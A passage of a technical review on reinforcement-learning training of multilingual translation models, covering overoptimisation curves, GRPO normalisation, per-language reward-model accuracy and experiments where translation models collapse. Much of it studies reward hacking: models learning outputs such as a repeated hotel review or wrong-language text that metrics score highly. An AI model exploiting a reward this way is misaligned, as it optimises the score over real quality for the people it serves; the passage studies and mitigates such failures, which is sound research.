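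$$Q(s)=s\,(\alpha-\gamma\ln s).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\gamma$ sets the later decline. Quality peaks at $s=e^{\alpha/\gamma-1}$ and falls back to its starting level at $e$ times that distance.

If $\gamma$ differs between languages, a stopping point that suits one language can be too late for another. As a constructed example, let $\alpha$ be 1 in both German and Icelandic, with $\gamma$ at 0.25 in German and 0.5 in Icelandic. German peaks at a distance of about 20 and Icelandic at about 2.7. A run that moves both to a distance of 10 leaves German 4.2 points better and Icelandic 1.5 points worse. The formula was fitted to experiments on English-style instructions, so applying it to separate languages is an extrapolation. DPO does not avoid the problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment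 Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that train directly on preferences, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality.

Languages with few human ratings are the obvious place to expect a steep decline. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, more rating data meant higher true quality and less overoptimisation, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since worked out how much movement a given amount of data can support. They prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true quality can be at most

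$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further drift cannot raise this ceiling and risks overoptimisation. Tests with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the predicted shape closely.

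The logarithm reduces the disadvantage of a language with few ratings. With $p=1$, going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the useful budget only from 7.6 to 12.2 and the ceiling on the gain by 27%. But $p$ also reflects how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. If German ratings do little to help a reward model judge Icelandic, very few comparisons may count for Icelandic. Aouad and colleagues did not study languages, so this reading of $p$ is conjecture.

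Developers can recognise reward error because B declines even when they train on B alone, and its reward rises while human ratings fall. More training on B's sentences should deepen the loss, whereas it would normally help if interference were the cause.

### Normalisation that gives noise full weight

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group, which gives small differences in reward the same weight as large ones. An alternative is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The table compares the two methods for four translations into each of two languages, with rewards on a scale from −25 to 0.

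| Language | Reward | GRPO advantage | Advantage with the batch's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2 | 1.34 | 0.99 |
| First | −4 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| First | −6 | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| First | −8 | −1.34 | −0.99 |
| Second | −10.0 | 1.34 | 0.05 |
| Second | −10.1 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Second | −10.2 | −0.45 | −0.02 |
| Second | −10.3 | −1.34 | −0.05 |

Under GRPO the two groups get identical advantages, although gaps of a tenth of a point in the second language could easily be noise. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives 1.16 and 0.39 instead of 1.34 and 0.45, but the two groups still match.) The last column still subtracts each group's own mean but divides by the standard deviation of all eight rewards, 3.02. The advantages in the second language are then a twentieth the size of those in the first, the same ratio as the differences in reward.

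Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, prove that, in general, each group's squared advantages add up to the same total under group scaling, while under batch scaling each group's total is proportional to its share of the variance in reward. *SeeUPO* (2026) adds that dividing by one number for the whole batch leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but dividing by a number that varies from prompt to prompt is not guaranteed to.

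Some recipes also subtract the batch's mean instead of the group's. In the example, all four translations into the second language would then get negative advantages, between −0.80 and −0.90. This offset averages out over many samples, but in a small batch it adds noise, and it brings back the differences in scale between languages that subtracting the group mean removes.

GRPO has thus been proven to treat reward differences unequally, but it is less certain whether this damages translation. Random errors in the reward push the model in different directions for different sentences and partly cancel, which leaves drift with no consistent direction. A small but consistent error, such as a slight preference for shorter Icelandic sentences, adds up, and GRPO amplifies it whenever the candidates hardly differ in anything else. If the reward is a sum of several scores, GRPO also tends to follow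 the score with the highest variance, as Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) showed in *MO-GRPO*.

Experiments on other tasks have given conflicting results on how much the divisor matters. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on graded rewards for writing and following instructions, and it improved faster and reached a higher peak without the division. *Magistral* (2025) found no significant difference between the methods. Li and colleagues, who trained models to recommend films and books, found group scaling better than batch scaling in their smallest film model and about equal in two larger ones. However, their rewards were 0 or 1, and they prove that with such rewards, in groups of eight, the weight given to different groups can vary by a factor of at most 1.51. Translation metrics give graded scores, for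 which this variation has no such bound.

An experimenter can test this explanation by changing only the divisor and keeping the reward, the data and the total size of the updates the same. If normalisation is the cause, the translation directions that recover should be those whose candidates had similar rewards. There would be no reason to expect that pattern if the cause were interference or sampling.

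### Unequal room for improvement and unequal sampling

B's own progress in the opening equation depends on its share of the update, $w_B$, and on how steeply its quality can still rise. If B supplies one prompt in a hundred, or its translations are already close to the best the model can produce, this progress is small. Small progress cannot lower B's quality by itself, but even a weak harmful effect from other directions can then outweigh it.

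Liu and colleagues tried to control both factors by sampling equally from translation directions of medium difficulty, which they defined as those with a starting spBLEU score between 1 and 20.

Tasks sampled equally often can still affect a shared model unequally if some produce larger gradients. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025), Wu, Samanta and colleagues used GRPO to train models on several tasks, sampling each with equal probability. Among three sets of mathematics problems, simple arithmetic had squared gradients up to 33 times as large as the others. Its gradients were therefore up to about 5.7 times as large, as if its learning rate had been raised by that factor, yet arithmetic soon stopped improving. In another mixture, programming problems had the largest gradients but some of the smallest gains.

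Wu and colleagues also sampled tasks in proportion to gradient size, to test whether tasks with large gradients might benefit from more training. Their 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 69.67 to 66.00. Neither rewards, advantages nor the length of prompts and answers explained the differences in gradient size between tasks. Gradients may not differ as much between translation directions as between arithmetic and hard mathematics, but balancing only the number of sentences does not show that the updates are balanced.

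Difficulty interacts with normalisation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) pointed out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that a model nearly always or nearly never gets right. For pass-or-fail rewards and very large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the weight on a small improvement as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

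where $p$ is now the rate of success. The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. A check on the output language is a pass-or-fail reward of this sort, so a direction in which the model seldom produces the right language could receive five times the weight of one in which it succeeds half the time. With only eight samples per sentence, though, 92% of the groups at a 1% success rate would contain nothing but failures. All eight would get the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from them.

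If language B lags because training samples too few of its prompts, its reward hardly changes during training, whereas errors in the reward model make its reward rise. When undersampling is the cause, adding prompts from B or multiplying its gradient by a constant should let it catch up. If B still lags with a large share of the prompts and an accurate reward model, it probably had little room to improve.

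### A penalty averaged over languages

A KL penalty keeps the average drift small, but the average says little about a rare language. If direction $d$ supplies a fraction $p_d$ of the prompts and drifts by $D_d$, the penalty acts on

$$\bar D=\sum_d p_d\,D_d.$$

Suppose that Icelandic makes up 1% of the prompts. If the model drifts by 10.9 in Icelandic and by 0.9 in every other language, the average drift $\bar D$ is 1.0. A developer who watches only $\bar D$ would conclude that the model has drifted little, although it has drifted about twelve times as far in Icelandic as in the other languages.

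This arithmetic shows that the penalty permits a large drift in a rare language. It does not show that the penalty causes one. The objective weights Icelandic rewards by the same 1% as Icelandic drift, and if the model could adjust its output for each prompt independently, the two weights would cancel. The best policy for a prompt $x$ would then be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

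which does not depend on how often Icelandic appears. Rarity matters because the weights are shared. When training on common languages pushes the model's Icelandic away from its starting point, the only resistance comes from the Icelandic prompts, and they carry 1% of the penalty.

GRPO's normalisation also changes how much reward it takes to overcome the penalty. Dividing rewards by a group's standard deviation has roughly the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by that standard deviation in the formula for $\pi^*$. In the normalisation example, the standard deviations are 2.24 and 0.11, so the effective $\beta$ is about 20 times smaller in the second language. A gap of 0.1 points there can move the model as far from its starting point as a gap of 2 points in the first language. This comparison is approximate because the standard deviations change as the model learns.

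Drift also predicts damage imperfectly. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a model increase KL without affecting quality, and that small, well-aimed changes can alter its behaviour greatly. In their experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point but did not improve quality at a given distance. A stronger penalty for Icelandic might therefore prevent late losses but also prevent some early gains.

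Measuring $D_d$ separately in each direction, including those outside the training set, would show whether any direction has drifted much further than the average. An experimenter could then limit the drift in each direction while keeping the overall average unchanged. If B recovers, the averaged penalty had allowed the loss, though interference or reward error may have caused it. If B declines even though its own drift is small, averaging is not the reason.

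## Tests of reward models in different languages

If errors in the reward cause losses in particular translation directions, reward models should agree with human raters less in some languages than in others. Researchers can check this without training a translation model. They use the reward model to score outputs that people have already judged, then count how often its scores match the human judgments.

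GRPO and best-of-k selection compare only translations of the same source sentence, so the most relevant tests measure how well a reward model ranks several translations of one sentence. Tests that rank whole translation systems average over many sentences, so a reward model can do well on them and still often give the wrong candidate the highest score.

### General-purpose reward models in 23 languages

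Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-REWARDBENCH*, tested reward models in 23 languages, mostly on chatbot tasks. They used Google Translate to translate about 2,870 items into each language from RewardBench, an English test. Each item has a prompt, a response that people preferred and one they rejected. A reward model passes an item if it gives the preferred response the higher score, so guessing would score 50%. The preference labels come from the English original, so the researchers checked whether they still held after translation by asking native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between the translated responses. After some corrections, the speakers agreed with the English labels 94% to 98% of the time.

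URM Llama 3.1 8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 64.0% in Hebrew and 79.8% in Spanish. Tülu 2.5 13B varied more, from 56.3% in Hindi to 75.2% in Portuguese. GPT-4 Turbo, a general language model used as a judge, ranged only from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. The average score across 23 models, calculated from the full results, ranged from 64.1% in Persian to 70.5% in Portuguese.

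Some of the gap between languages could come from the test itself, because poorly translated items are harder to judge. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with a weaker system, scores fell by 1% to 3%. But poor translation cannot explain URM's weak result in Hebrew. GPT-4 Turbo scored 82.4% on the same items, so they were translated well enough to judge.

Only a separate part of the benchmark measures how well a reward model judges translations, and it covers just German and Chinese, each paired with English. Translators rated five translations of each source text from 1 to 6. Each translation direction has 100 easy pairs, which compare the best translation with the worst, and 100 hard pairs, whose ratings are closer. Gehrmann later ran the QE metric COMETKiwi on the hard pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ordered correctly.

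| Direction | GPT-4o | URM Llama 3.1 8B | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71 | 67 | 59 |
| English to German | 61 | 60 | 68 |
| Chinese to English | 77 | 72 | 59 |
| English to Chinese | 80 | 74 | 86 |

With 100 pairs per direction, a score near 70% has a standard error of almost 5 points, so chance could account for most of these differences, but it is unlikely to explain COMETKiwi's 27-point gap between the two Chinese directions. COMETKiwi was also less accurate on translations into English, although English usually has the most data. A reward model's accuracy therefore has to be measured for each direction, since a single figure for "Chinese" would hide that the reward is much weaker in one direction than in the other.

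### Agreement with human ratings at WMT

The annual WMT evaluation tests translation metrics on a larger scale. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared 48 metrics on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems per pair. Human annotators used ESA for 14 pairs and MQM for Japanese to Chinese and English to Korean.

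The main measure for ranking systems is soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of translation systems, a significance test on the human ratings gives a p-value $p_h$ for one system being better than the other, and the same test on the metric's scores gives $p_m$. The measure is the average of

$$1-|p_h-p_m|$$

over all pairs of systems. For single passages, the researchers counted how often the metric put two translations of the same source in the same order as a human rater, with ties as a possible answer. This second measure is closer to what GRPO needs. The table shows averages over the 14 language pairs that had human reference translations.

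| Metric | What it reads | Ranking systems | Ranking translations of one passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | Source and translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| chrF | Translation and reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Source and translation | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi | Source and translation | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src | Source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |

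The organisers included the two Sentinel metrics as controls. Sentinel-src gives every translation of a passage the same score, so its 0.509 shows roughly how well a metric can score at ranking systems without any information about the translations. COMETKiwi scored only slightly higher, and on both measures it came below a metric that does not use the source. GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking systems but mediocre at ranking translations of the same passage, so a metric that ranks systems well may still be a poor reward.

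This test was unusually hard because the organisers chose difficult source texts and long passages. Lavie and colleagues suggest that these choices, and the wider range of languages, may explain why learned metrics did poorly. COMETKiwi may do better on the short sentences that most reward training uses.

The best metric also depended on the language pair, so a developer who uses one metric for all languages will get less accurate judgments in some of them. Human raters ranked the reference translations above every system in pairs such as English to Icelandic, but only in the middle of the ranking in English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German. chrF's accuracy in ranking systems was 0.152 lower in the second group than in the first, while the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a judge that doesn't use references, was 0.199 higher.

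### Failures that metrics overlook

The differences between languages were sharpest for translations that a human rater had scored below 10 out of 100. Lavie and colleagues tested whether each metric could identify these translations. They used F1, which combines the share of flagged translations that were truly that bad with the share of all such translations that the metric flagged. They gave each metric the cut-off that suited it best, so the figures are optimistic.

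| Translation from English into | Second human rater | COMETKiwi | MetricX-25-QE | Claude 4 as judge | Source only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98 | 84 | 77 | 77 | 76 |
| Serbian | 86 | 55 | 51 | 73 | 8 |
| Bhojpuri | 78 | 58 | 45 | 61 | 18 |
| Icelandic | 46 | 41 | 45 | 49 | 26 |
| Estonian | 24 | 14 | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Russian | 13 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 13 |

The last column shows what a metric can score without looking at the translation. In Arabic that is 76, probably because terrible translations were so common. If about 61% of translations were terrible, flagging every one would score 76. MetricX-25-QE's 77 in Arabic is therefore barely better than flagging everything, while its 51 in Serbian reflects some ability to detect terrible translations. In Estonian and Russian, the second human rater did little better than the metrics. People disagreed about which translations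 were terrible, so the low scores there are weak evidence against any metric.

In Arabic, Serbian and Bhojpuri, many of the failures were off-target output. Systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, used the Latin alphabet where the task required Serbian Cyrillic, or mixed several languages instead of writing Bhojpuri. People noticed these errors at once. If a reward is nearly the same for both kinds of Arabic, it does little to train a translation model to write Egyptian, and adding a language check that accepts any kind of Arabic would not fix this.

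Another test at WMT25, GAMBIT+, needed no human ratings. It pairs two translations of a source text that leaves a worker's gender open. The translations differ only in that gender, so a fair metric should score them almost equally. The test covers English, Turkish and Finnish sources and 11 target languages. All ten metrics in the analysis showed a statistically significant difference, and most favoured the masculine version overall, which is the kind of consistent error that GRPO can amplify. On a normalised scale, the average gap was under 4% for some metrics and over 100% for one. Gaps tended to be larger for English sources and for targets such as Arabic, Russian and Icelandic.

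### Languages with few human ratings

Metrics perform worst for languages in which very few people have rated translations. A third WMT25 test contains about 12,770 human ratings for 11 pairs of an African language with English, French or Portuguese. It measures how well metrics agree with these ratings by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. Most metrics stayed below 0.4, and for Portuguese and Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, the correlation was about 0.1.

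The strongest learned metric was MetricX-25, which has 12 billion parameters and was trained on WMT ratings collected between 2015 and 2023. It did about as well as chrF, a simple character-overlap score, so training on years of ratings in other languages added very little here. chrF can't replace a learned metric as a reward for such languages, because it needs reference translations. The African test set is part of a collection of more than 73,000 ratings, about 5,600 per language pair, which developers could use to train a metric for these languages.

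Met-BOUQuET, the collection of human ratings for 161 translation directions from Alastruey and colleagues, covers many more languages. They used it to test their own QE metric, BLASER 3, which builds on a model that represents sentences from different languages in one shared numerical space. BLASER 3 accepts source text in more than 1,600 languages, and its correlation with the human ratings was several points higher than that of earlier metrics.

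BLASER 3's wide coverage applies to the source language, but judging a translation also requires knowing the target language. Low-resource translation fails most often on the target side. Alastruey and colleagues found that earlier models could often interpret poorly supported languages but not write them. Met-BOUQuET's human ratings cover 161 translation directions, which can involve at most 322 languages, so they cannot show whether BLASER 3 works for most of the 1,600 it accepts. BLASER 3 could also correlate better with human ratings overall and still barely agree with them in some directions, as the Emakhuwa result shows for other metrics.

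The successor to the 2025 task covers 21 language pairs (WMT, 2026). Eleven are new, including English to Northern Sámi, Ligurian and Ladin. The organisers removed English to Korean because they could not obtain human evaluations, and English to Japanese because they feared the same problem. Human ratings can therefore be scarce even for high-resource languages. The organisers also replaced references written from scratch with corrected machine translations or synthetic references. The 2025 results suggest that metrics such as chrF will be less reliable where those references are poor.

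### Universal translations

All of these tests use translations that researchers chose or wrote in advance. Reward training searches for high-scoring outputs and may find some that no test contains. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation models this way to expose flaws in the metrics.

They first trained small models in the ordinary way for six directions, between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish. They then fine-tuned each model with one metric at a time by minimum risk training, which minimises

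$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{\hat y\in\mathcal{Y}(x)}P(\hat y\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat y,y).$$

Here $x$ is a source sentence, $y$ its reference and $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ a set of 12 candidate translations. The loss $\Delta$ falls as the metric's score rises, so the model shifts probability towards candidates with higher scores. This training objective is close to the reward objective without its KL penalty.

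The table shows how scores changed when BLEURT was the reward, measured at the point where BLEURT peaked. COMET can fall by more than 100% because its scores can become negative.

| Direction | BLEURT (the reward) | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100.0% | −435.0% |
| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349.4% |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% |
| German to English | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% |
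| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% |

Translation quality collapsed from English into German and Chinese and fell from English into Finnish, while translation into English was mostly stable. The German model had learned to translate unrelated sentences as a garbled hotel review praising the location and the staff. Two nearly identical versions of this review made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. BLEURT, whose scores here mostly lie between 0 and 1, gave the review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when the reference was a wish for sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such an output a universal translation because it scores well against any reference. BLEURT does not take the source sentence as input, so it could not use the source to detect the error.

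BARTScore, a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to a text, had a similar flaw in five of the six directions. For German to English, the output it scored highest was the word "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. Using COMET as the reward caused no such collapse, but it lowered BLEU in every direction.

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the German–English training data, which contains many similar reviews. The translation model could easily produce such sentences, and BLEURT's own training data came partly from the same kind of text. This explanation applies less easily to Chinese, where the training corpus was different. The stable results for translation into English don't prove that BLEURT is safe there, because a search can miss a flaw. BLEURT scores peaked after 100 to 550 training steps for translation into English, compared with 1,400 to 5,750 for translation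 from English.

For English to German, a reward that combined BLEURT with either COMET or BERTScore, which compares translation and reference word by word, prevented the collapse. The repeated sentences disappeared, and the output became as varied as the human references. Mixing in ordinary training on reference translations also stabilised the model.

These results come from an older generation of metrics and small translation models. CoDrift, another of the WMT25 tests, checks newer QE metrics for a related weakness. In three language pairs, a language model wrote translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. COMETKiwi, MetricX and a third metric, ReMedy, often scored them highly, even though QE metrics take the source as input. CoDrift does not repeat the search, because its bad translations came from researchers' instructions rather than training on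 the metric, and each one starts correctly. A newer metric could therefore fail on CoDrift without having a universal translation.

### From a weak reward to a damaged model

Training can still improve translation when a reward model agrees poorly with human raters, because disagreement that is independent noise only slows improvement. The correlation of 0.1 for Emakhuwa could therefore mean that training would have almost no effect, or that it would lead the model to produce nonsense. Training can also go wrong when agreement is good. BLEURT belongs to a class of metrics that match human ratings better than word overlap does, and it still rewarded the hotel review.

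Gureja and colleagues leave open whether reward models that do well on their benchmark also train better language models. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested this for general chatbot tasks. They used nine leading reward models to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B by DPO on the same 8,000 prompts, then collected 12,190 human votes in blind comparisons of the results. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original model, but within the margin of error. Among these reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, the English test on which *M-REWARDBENCH* is based, tended to give worse results after training.

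Accuracy on real human preferences was a better guide. It predicted the outcome best, with a correlation of up to 0.80, when Frick and colleagues used each reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories instead of its average. Their explanation is that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. The categories were subjects such as mathematics and coding, and the study covered only nine models, so it is conjecture that the weakest language matters in the same way for translation.

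The WMT25 results give more direct but less clear evidence of exploitation. Some of the competing translation systems had used automatic metrics in training or tuning. When Lavie and colleagues removed the systems likely to have done so, COMET's accuracy in ranking the rest rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25-QE's from 0.681 to 0.747, while chrF's barely changed. These gains are consistent with tuned systems having learned to score well on COMET and MetricX, but Sentinel-cand, which served only as a control and takes only the translation as input, gained more than either, rising from 0.572 to 0.684. The tuned systems may have learned to write text that scores well on any metric of this type, or the remaining systems may have been easier to rank.

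## Experiments that train four translation directions together

Testing a reward model can reveal that it is weak in some language, but only training a translation model with it shows how that weakness affects the translation model. He and colleagues presented the clearest published case of scores for different translation directions diverging under a shared reward at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in June 2024. Their models are now several generations old, and many developers have since moved from best-of-k selection to GRPO. The experiments remain useful because the tables give a score for every direction, model and reward.

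### Two models, three rewards and two sets of directions

The two base models were Llama-2-7B, a general language model, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a dedicated translation model for 200 languages. In NLLB-200-1.3B, one part of the network processes the source text and another generates the translation.

Each model went through two separate experiments, with every language pair translated in both directions. The high-resource experiment covered English–German and English–Chinese. The low-resource experiment covered English–Ukrainian and Ukrainian–Czech, using 200,000 sentence pairs for SFT and 84,000 source sentences for the reward stage. In each experiment, a model trained on all four directions together, with the same number of examples for each, so unequal sampling cannot explain why some directions did better than others.

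Each experiment used one of three QE models as the reward. COMET-QE-DA was trained on direct assessments, in which people score a whole translation from 0 to 100. COMET-QE-MQM is the same model after further training on MQM ratings. UniTE-MUP can score a translation with or without a reference, and He and colleagues used it without one. Two translation models, two sets of four directions and three rewards give 12 combinations, or 48 results for single directions.

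Both models were trained by best-of-k selection with eight candidates per sentence. Llama was trained for 10 rounds of 1,024 sentences, for a total of about 2,560 sentences per direction. NLLB was trained for 20 rounds at ten times Llama's learning rate.

### Three directions collapse and the average rises

The most striking result came from NLLB in the low-resource experiment, with COMET-QE-DA as the reward. The table compares the model after SFT and after reward training.

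| Direction | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | COMET before | COMET after | chrF before | chrF after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 70.2 | 72.5 | 83.1 | 85.2 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Ukrainian to English | 62.7 | 33.2 | 71.1 | 64.7 | 45.3 | 10.2 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 61.5 | 29.7 | 73.2 | 70.5 | 36.6 | 10.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 43.4 | 30.1 | 57.3 | 73.8 | 25.7 | 10.3 |
| Mean | 59.4 | 41.4 | 71.2 | 73.6 | 39.5 | 20.7 |

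English to Ukrainian improved on all three metrics, but the other three directions collapsed according to BLEURT and chrF. The collapse cannot be an artifact of learned metrics, because chrF is not learned. He and colleagues read the translations and found that off-target output had caused it.

The reward encouraged translations into the wrong language, because a QE model receives the source and the translation but no label for the requested language. Such a translation can therefore score highest among the candidates if it is faithful to the source, and each round of training then makes these errors more common. In one run, they stayed rare through the early and middle rounds and then surged. In the most severe case, BLEURT fell from the start of training while the reward kept rising.

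With the other two rewards, English to Ukrainian again improved while the other three directions got worse. Mean BLEURT fell to 51.9 with COMET-QE-MQM and to 39.4 with UniTE-MUP. One possible reason is that English to Ukrainian was already the strongest direction, so the model may have produced few candidates in the wrong language. This is conjecture, because the results do not include off-target rates for each direction.

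### Why COMET missed the collapse

The rise in average COMET came almost entirely from Czech to Ukrainian, which gained 16.5 points. English to Ukrainian gained 2.1, while Ukrainian to English lost 6.4 and Ukrainian to Czech lost 2.7. The Czech-to-Ukrainian output scored 73.8 on COMET but only 10.3 on chrF, which would be explained if the output kept the meaning but was in a language other than Ukrainian.

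Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this weakness in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*. They took one online system's translations of the same English sentences into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese, then scored all three against the Ukrainian references. The table gives the COMET scores on a 100-point scale.

| Text scored as a Ukrainian translation | COMET |
|---|---|
| The system's Ukrainian translation | 83.2 |
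| Its Russian translation | 80.7 |
| Its Chinese translation | 54.0 |
| Fluent but unrelated Ukrainian sentences | 47.2 |
| Empty lines | 32.9 |

Translating into Russian instead of Ukrainian lowered the COMET score by only 2.5 points. COMET starts from a language model pretrained on many languages, and nothing in its design requires the translation to be in the target language. The human ratings used to train it also come mostly from valid translations, so they include few examples of how people rate text in the wrong language. Zouhar and colleagues left the reference-free version out of this test because, without a reference, its input doesn't indicate the target language.

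The same was true of the reward in the collapsed run. He et al. suggest that COMET and the COMET-QE rewards may share the weakness because they are so similar, which would make this a case of metric interference.

Newer metrics have not solved the problem. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), an LLM judge's ratings of a small Gemma model's Javanese translations fell sharply, but the translations' xCOMET score rose by 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1. This probably happened because the model was writing Indonesian.

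### Why Llama improved under the same reward

With the same reward and directions but half as many rounds of training, Llama improved everywhere. Its BLEURT scores changed as follows.

| Direction | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 64.0 | 68.0 | +4.0 |
| Ukrainian to English | 66.0 | 71.1 | +5.1 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 53.2 | 69.5 | +16.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 51.3 | 69.9 | +18.6 |
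| Mean | 58.6 | 69.6 | +11.0 |

chrF also rose in every direction, so this improvement was not confined to learned metrics. A weak starting point cannot explain why NLLB collapsed, since Llama's mean BLEURT before reward training was slightly lower than NLLB's.

One possible explanation is that NLLB had more opportunity to drift because it trained with a higher learning rate and for more rounds. Another is the way each model receives the target language: NLLB uses a special token, whereas Llama follows a plain-language prompt. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that, after supervised fine-tuning, models steered by language tokens lost control of target languages missing from the training data, while instruction-following models held up better. That finding applies only loosely here, because NLLB's training included all of its target languages.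 Training NLLB with Llama's learning rate and number of rounds would help separate the two explanations.

Overoptimisation occurred in three of the four runs with COMET-QE-DA, so it affected at least one of the two Llama runs. In all but the most severe case, BLEURT rose before it fell, and choosing an earlier checkpoint could preserve much of the gain. With COMET-QE-MQM as the reward, Llama's mean BLEURT in the low-resource experiment rose by 2.9 points, but chrF fell from 43.1 to 40.6 for English to Ukrainian and from 51.1 to 48.1 for Ukrainian to English.

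### A penalty for the wrong language or length

To stop these failures, He and colleagues changed the reward to

$$r^{+}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r(x,y)-P & \text{if } |y|/|x|\notin[L,U]\text{ or } y \text{ is in the wrong language,}\\ r(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $|y|/|x|$ is the translation's length divided by the source's, both in tokens. The penalty $P$ is infinite, so a flagged candidate always scores lower than an acceptable one. They call training with this reward RAFT+, after RAFT, the best-of-k algorithm they used.

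The language identifier Lingua checks the language. The length limits $L$ and $U$ come from the SFT data for each language pair and cover the most common half of the length ratios. The rule is strict, since about half of the example translations would fail it, but sampling eight candidates makes it workable. If each candidate had an independent 50% chance of passing, all eight would fail for only one sentence in 256.

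The penalty reversed the collapse. In the NLLB run with COMET-QE-DA, mean BLEURT reached 65.9, compared with 59.4 before reward training and 41.4 without the penalty. Ukrainian to English rose to 67.0, Ukrainian to Czech to 70.3 and Czech to Ukrainian to 55.1. English to Ukrainian reached 71.3, a smaller gain than without the penalty. COMET scores were still misleading for Czech to Ukrainian, where the collapsed model scored 73.8 and the model trained with the penalty scored 72.0, although the penalty raised chrF from 10.3 to 43.3.

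Across all 48 results, BLEURT fell in 14 without the penalty, all in NLLB models, by as much as 34.6 points. With the penalty, it fell in seven, by at most 2.2 points. Only three of those seven declines exceed the BLEURT gap at which, according to Kocmi and colleagues, human raters agree with the metric 80% of the time. Because the two rules always operated together, the results do not separate the recovery due to checking the language from that due to checking the length.

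Some overoptimisation probably remained. With UniTE-MUP as the reward, NLLB's mean BLEURT in the high-resource experiment fell from 61.2 to 60.5 despite the penalty. He and colleagues suspect the cause is errors that neither rule detects, such as invented content of a normal length in the right language. They also tried minimum risk training, the method that Yan and colleagues had used to expose universal translations. It too overoptimised without the penalty, and adding the penalty kept it from converging reliably.

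Professional translators compared Llama's translations before and after training with the penalty, for English and Chinese only. The poster by He and colleagues reports the translators' choices.

| Direction | Preferred the trained model | No preference | Preferred the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 24.1% | 68.4% | 7.5% |
| Chinese to English | 31.4% | 55.9% | 12.5% |

Most comparisons were ties, but for English to Chinese the trained model won about three times as often as it lost. BLEURT scores for English to Chinese had changed by no more than 0.7 points under any of the three rewards, so BLEURT may have missed a real improvement. The translators did not rate any NLLB output or any translations involving Ukrainian or Czech, so the evidence for the collapse consists of automatic scores and the researchers' own reading.

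### Gains into English, stagnation out of English

In the high-resource experiment, NLLB showed a different kind of imbalance. The table gives BLEURT scores for both models, trained with COMET-QE-MQM as the reward and with the penalty. The last column is the gap between the SFT model and the best WMT 2022 system, a rough measure of the room for improvement.

| Model and direction | Before | After | Difference | Distance to best system |
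|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, German to English | 52.5 | 71.8 | +19.3 | 21.3 |
| NLLB, Chinese to English | 48.4 | 62.9 | +14.5 | 20.5 |
| NLLB, English to German | 74.8 | 74.4 | −0.4 | 3.1 |
| NLLB, English to Chinese | 69.1 | 68.4 | −0.7 | 3.7 |
| Llama, German to English | 70.5 | 72.4 | +1.9 | 3.3 |
| Llama, Chinese to English | 62.3 | 65.6 | +3.3 | 6.6 |
| Llama, English to German | 68.2 | 75.7 | +7.5 | 9.7 |
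| Llama, English to Chinese | 69.3 | 70.0 | +0.7 | 3.5 |

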